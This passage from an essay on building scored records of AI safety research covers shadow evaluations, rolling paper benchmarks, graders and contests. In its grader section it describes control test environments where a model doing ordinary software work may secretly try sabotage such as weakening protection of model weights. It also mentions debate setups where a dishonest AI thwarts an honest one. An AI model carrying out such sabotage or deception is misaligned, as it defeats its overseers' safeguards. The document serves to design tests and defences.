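All three views apply best to problems with a score. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that there is a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on easily verified tasks and on open-ended ones. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but think most tests of progress towards this cover only verifiable tasks.

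Their main evidence is *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), which introduces shadow evaluations, in which an agent tackles the central question of a good unpublished paper and the paper's authors grade the result. The agent can't have seen the answer in training, and the graders know the problem well. The team tried this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS, giving agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the research questions, and the reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers.

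An older result shows a similar pattern. In a 2025 study of computational experiments, agents tested with GPT-4o passed 97.9% of checks on experimental design but only 36.1% of checks on their conclusions, according to *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?*.

These results are good evidence of a gap, but two papers tested at one time can't show that it is growing. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the evaluations regularly with newer models through their new non-profit, STABL. If agents start to pass shadow evaluations about as quickly as they have mastered graded tasks, the argument will look much weaker.

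If the gap grows, safety research could suffer more than capabilities research. Bowkis and colleagues observe that capabilities researchers can usually train a model, measure it, adjust the training and repeat. Alignment researchers have to rely on indirect measures and judge what they mean. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capabilities because the remaining failures will need longer experiments. A record of graded safety tasks would speed up the work agents already do well, but might do little for the rest.

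### Four ways to build a record

Combining today's safety benchmarks wouldn't produce such a record. Li and colleagues chose not to merge results from their 40 benchmarks into a single score because the measures were too different. These benchmarks also mostly rank models instead of research methods. The table compares four other sources. Its numbers are rough estimates based on the assumptions explained below.

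| Source | Likely worked examples | Who checks the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Methods found by agents | 50 to 100 distinct ones from the August study | the original team's grader, then anyone who reruns the code |
| A rolling benchmark of new papers | about 40 a year | organisers, using the papers' results |
| New benchmarks of the kind UK AISI wants | none until people or agents attempt them | benchmark designers, who know some of the answers |
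| A new contest | about 10 per task | organisers, using hidden tests |

### Publishing what agents find

The August study produced 1,601 scored methods with their code, and a monitor rejected any accompanying paper that left out a detail needed to repeat the work. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* links to a public repository of code and benchmarks. Wen and colleagues released their test environment, data and human baselines. They also published pseudocode for five of the agents' methods, which scored between 0.62 and 0.93.

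A full set of 1,601 methods would include the failures that are mostly missing from Kaggle's published solutions. But it would cover only ten problems, and many of the methods are close variations on one another. If each problem has five to ten substantially different approaches, the set contains 50 to 100 distinct worked examples. Outsiders could check the scores with fairly little compute. Repeating all 1,601 half-hour training runs would take about 800 GPU-hours, plus grading time.

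Publishing the record would make it easier for the scores to become targets. Future models would probably see the benchmarks and the winning methods in pretraining, so they might do well on these tests without being any safer. New agents might also copy the most common technique for each problem instead of looking for a better one. To limit this, the publishers could keep some tests secret and replace them regularly. They could also rerun old methods on each new generation of models, which would supply the missing history.

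### A rolling benchmark of new papers

Organisers could also build tasks from recent safety papers. The agent would get a paper's question, data and methods and try to reproduce its results. Organisers would use only papers published after the models finished training, to prevent contamination. Each year, the older papers could become public worked examples and new ones could replace them in the test. Scores from different years wouldn't be comparable, but organisers could compare old and new models by running both on the same recent papers.

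Machine learning already has tests like this. Ding and colleagues list PaperBench, in which agents replicate AI research papers from scratch, and CORE-Bench, in which they reproduce published computational results. A safety version could reasonably start from Arb Research's review of work in 2025, which has about 800 links. If one in twenty links leads to a paper with usable data, code and a clear numerical result, that gives about 40 tasks a year, each with one human solution. At that rate, matching the 148 source contests behind MLE-InsightForge would take nearly four years.

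This kind of benchmark gives an agent full marks for reproducing a mistaken result, which is a serious weakness. Organisers would therefore need to rerun the original experiments or have other experts check them. A single paper also doesn't rank many solutions to the same problem, so the benchmark would provide examples but few human scores.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving an agent the notes, drafts and code from partway through a finished research project, then testing how well it continues the work compared with the original team. The agent could learn from such a record why a team dropped one experiment and tried another, which published papers rarely explain.

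They also propose a way to score summaries of research. One agent would replace a large body of work with a few new studies that capture its main lessons. A second agent would see only those studies and try to predict the original work's conclusions, and more accurate predictions would earn a higher score. This turns a matter of judgement into a measurable task, though it would still reward an agent for preserving mistakes in the original work.

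*Into the Unknown* (2026) shows how a benchmark could test more than whether an agent can reproduce a paper. It has 15 open research problems, each based on a direction for further work suggested by an author of an existing paper. The agent gets the paper, code and data, and rules about what it can and can't change. A grading agent answers detailed questions from two rubrics, one on the research direction and one on integrity. The same format would suit safety research, but experts would have to check a sample of the grades because a language model would assign them.

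Shadow evaluations could add higher-quality examples. After a paper comes out, organisers could publish the human solution beside the agent's attempt and the authors' criticisms of it. Each evaluation needs hours of expert time, so this would probably yield only a handful of examples a year.

### Building graders for harder problems

One objection to any scored record is that it draws effort towards problems that are easy to measure. Nearly all the safety contests with hidden answers are already about backdoors. Wen and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that giving well-specified problems to agents should free people to work on vaguer ones. But employers and funders would have to let people switch, and they may prefer work that produces a rising score.

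The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has asked researchers to make difficult problems measurable. Its *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* lists work it would like to see on scalable oversight and control. The institute asks for debate questions on which a dishonest AI could stop an honest one from efficiently pointing out the dishonest one's mistakes, and for realistic alignment problems on which more capable models do no better, or even do worse.

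UK AISI also wants a benchmark for judging research advice, with scores that don't simply rise as AI improves in general. This would answer the objection that many safety scores mostly measure capability. It would be hard to build because safety researchers often disagree about which projects are worth doing.

The control requests are closer to having a reliable grader. UK AISI wants realistic test environments in which a model has an ordinary job, such as writing software, and may also try to carry out some sabotage, such as weakening the protection around a model's weights. Researchers then test safeguards against it. UK AISI sets several conditions:

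- Weaker models must be much worse at the ordinary job. Otherwise, a developer could avoid the problem by giving the job to a weaker model that it trusts.
- The sabotage mustn't require tools that the ordinary job doesn't, because any use of them would give the model away.
- Both the attacking and defending teams must be able to know what kinds of sabotage are possible.

The organisers can tell whether the sabotage happened, much as they know which models have backdoors, so they could score each safeguard on how often it stops sabotage and how much ordinary work still gets done. Environments like these would provide graders for a topic that lacks contests, but worked examples would come only as people and agents submitted safeguards.

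Chen and colleagues suggest a tool that takes a few examples of a failure nobody has measured yet and builds a realistic test for it. They also propose training a model to predict the failures of the next generation of AI systems from the failures and training of earlier ones. The known failures of past generations would serve as the correct answers, so this idea depends on developers keeping good records.

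### Contests and grants

Of the four approaches, a contest is the most direct way to get ranked human results. Organisers could give everyone the same small model, ask them to reduce one kind of bad behaviour, and return scores on several benchmarks during the contest. The final ranking would use hidden benchmarks and an audit with a tool such as Petri. If 50 teams entered and one in five published its code, the contest would produce ten worked examples. Agents could enter too, and at the August study's prices, five of them would cost less than $1,000 in model fees. People and agents would get the same feedback, unlike in Anthropic's comparison.

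The hidden tests would have to differ from the public ones. Otherwise, a method that works on only one benchmark, like some in the August study, might win.

Some funding is available for experiments on this scale. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's model-training service, to researchers working on the safety of models with public weights. The credits could pay for trying many methods, but a grant alone doesn't give separate projects a shared test. Funders could get more worked examples from the same money by asking recipients to report scores on a few common tasks and release their code.

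Graded safety tasks can also make agents better at AI research in general, and an agent that learns to design experiments or improve a training method can use those skills to make models more powerful. This probably adds only modestly to the risk while capabilities developers already have thousands of Kaggle tasks and their own private ones. It is more worrying when the task itself teaches a dangerous skill, as a computer security task could.

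One of the projects that Thinking Machines Lab suggests funding would test whether training can improve a model's defensive security skills, such as detecting attacks, while adding as little as possible to its ability to carry them out. A contest could score both, so that a method that adds ten points to defence and nine to attack would lose to one that adds six to defence and one to attack. The organisers would still need to read the winning code before releasing it, in case someone could reverse the method by swapping the training data.
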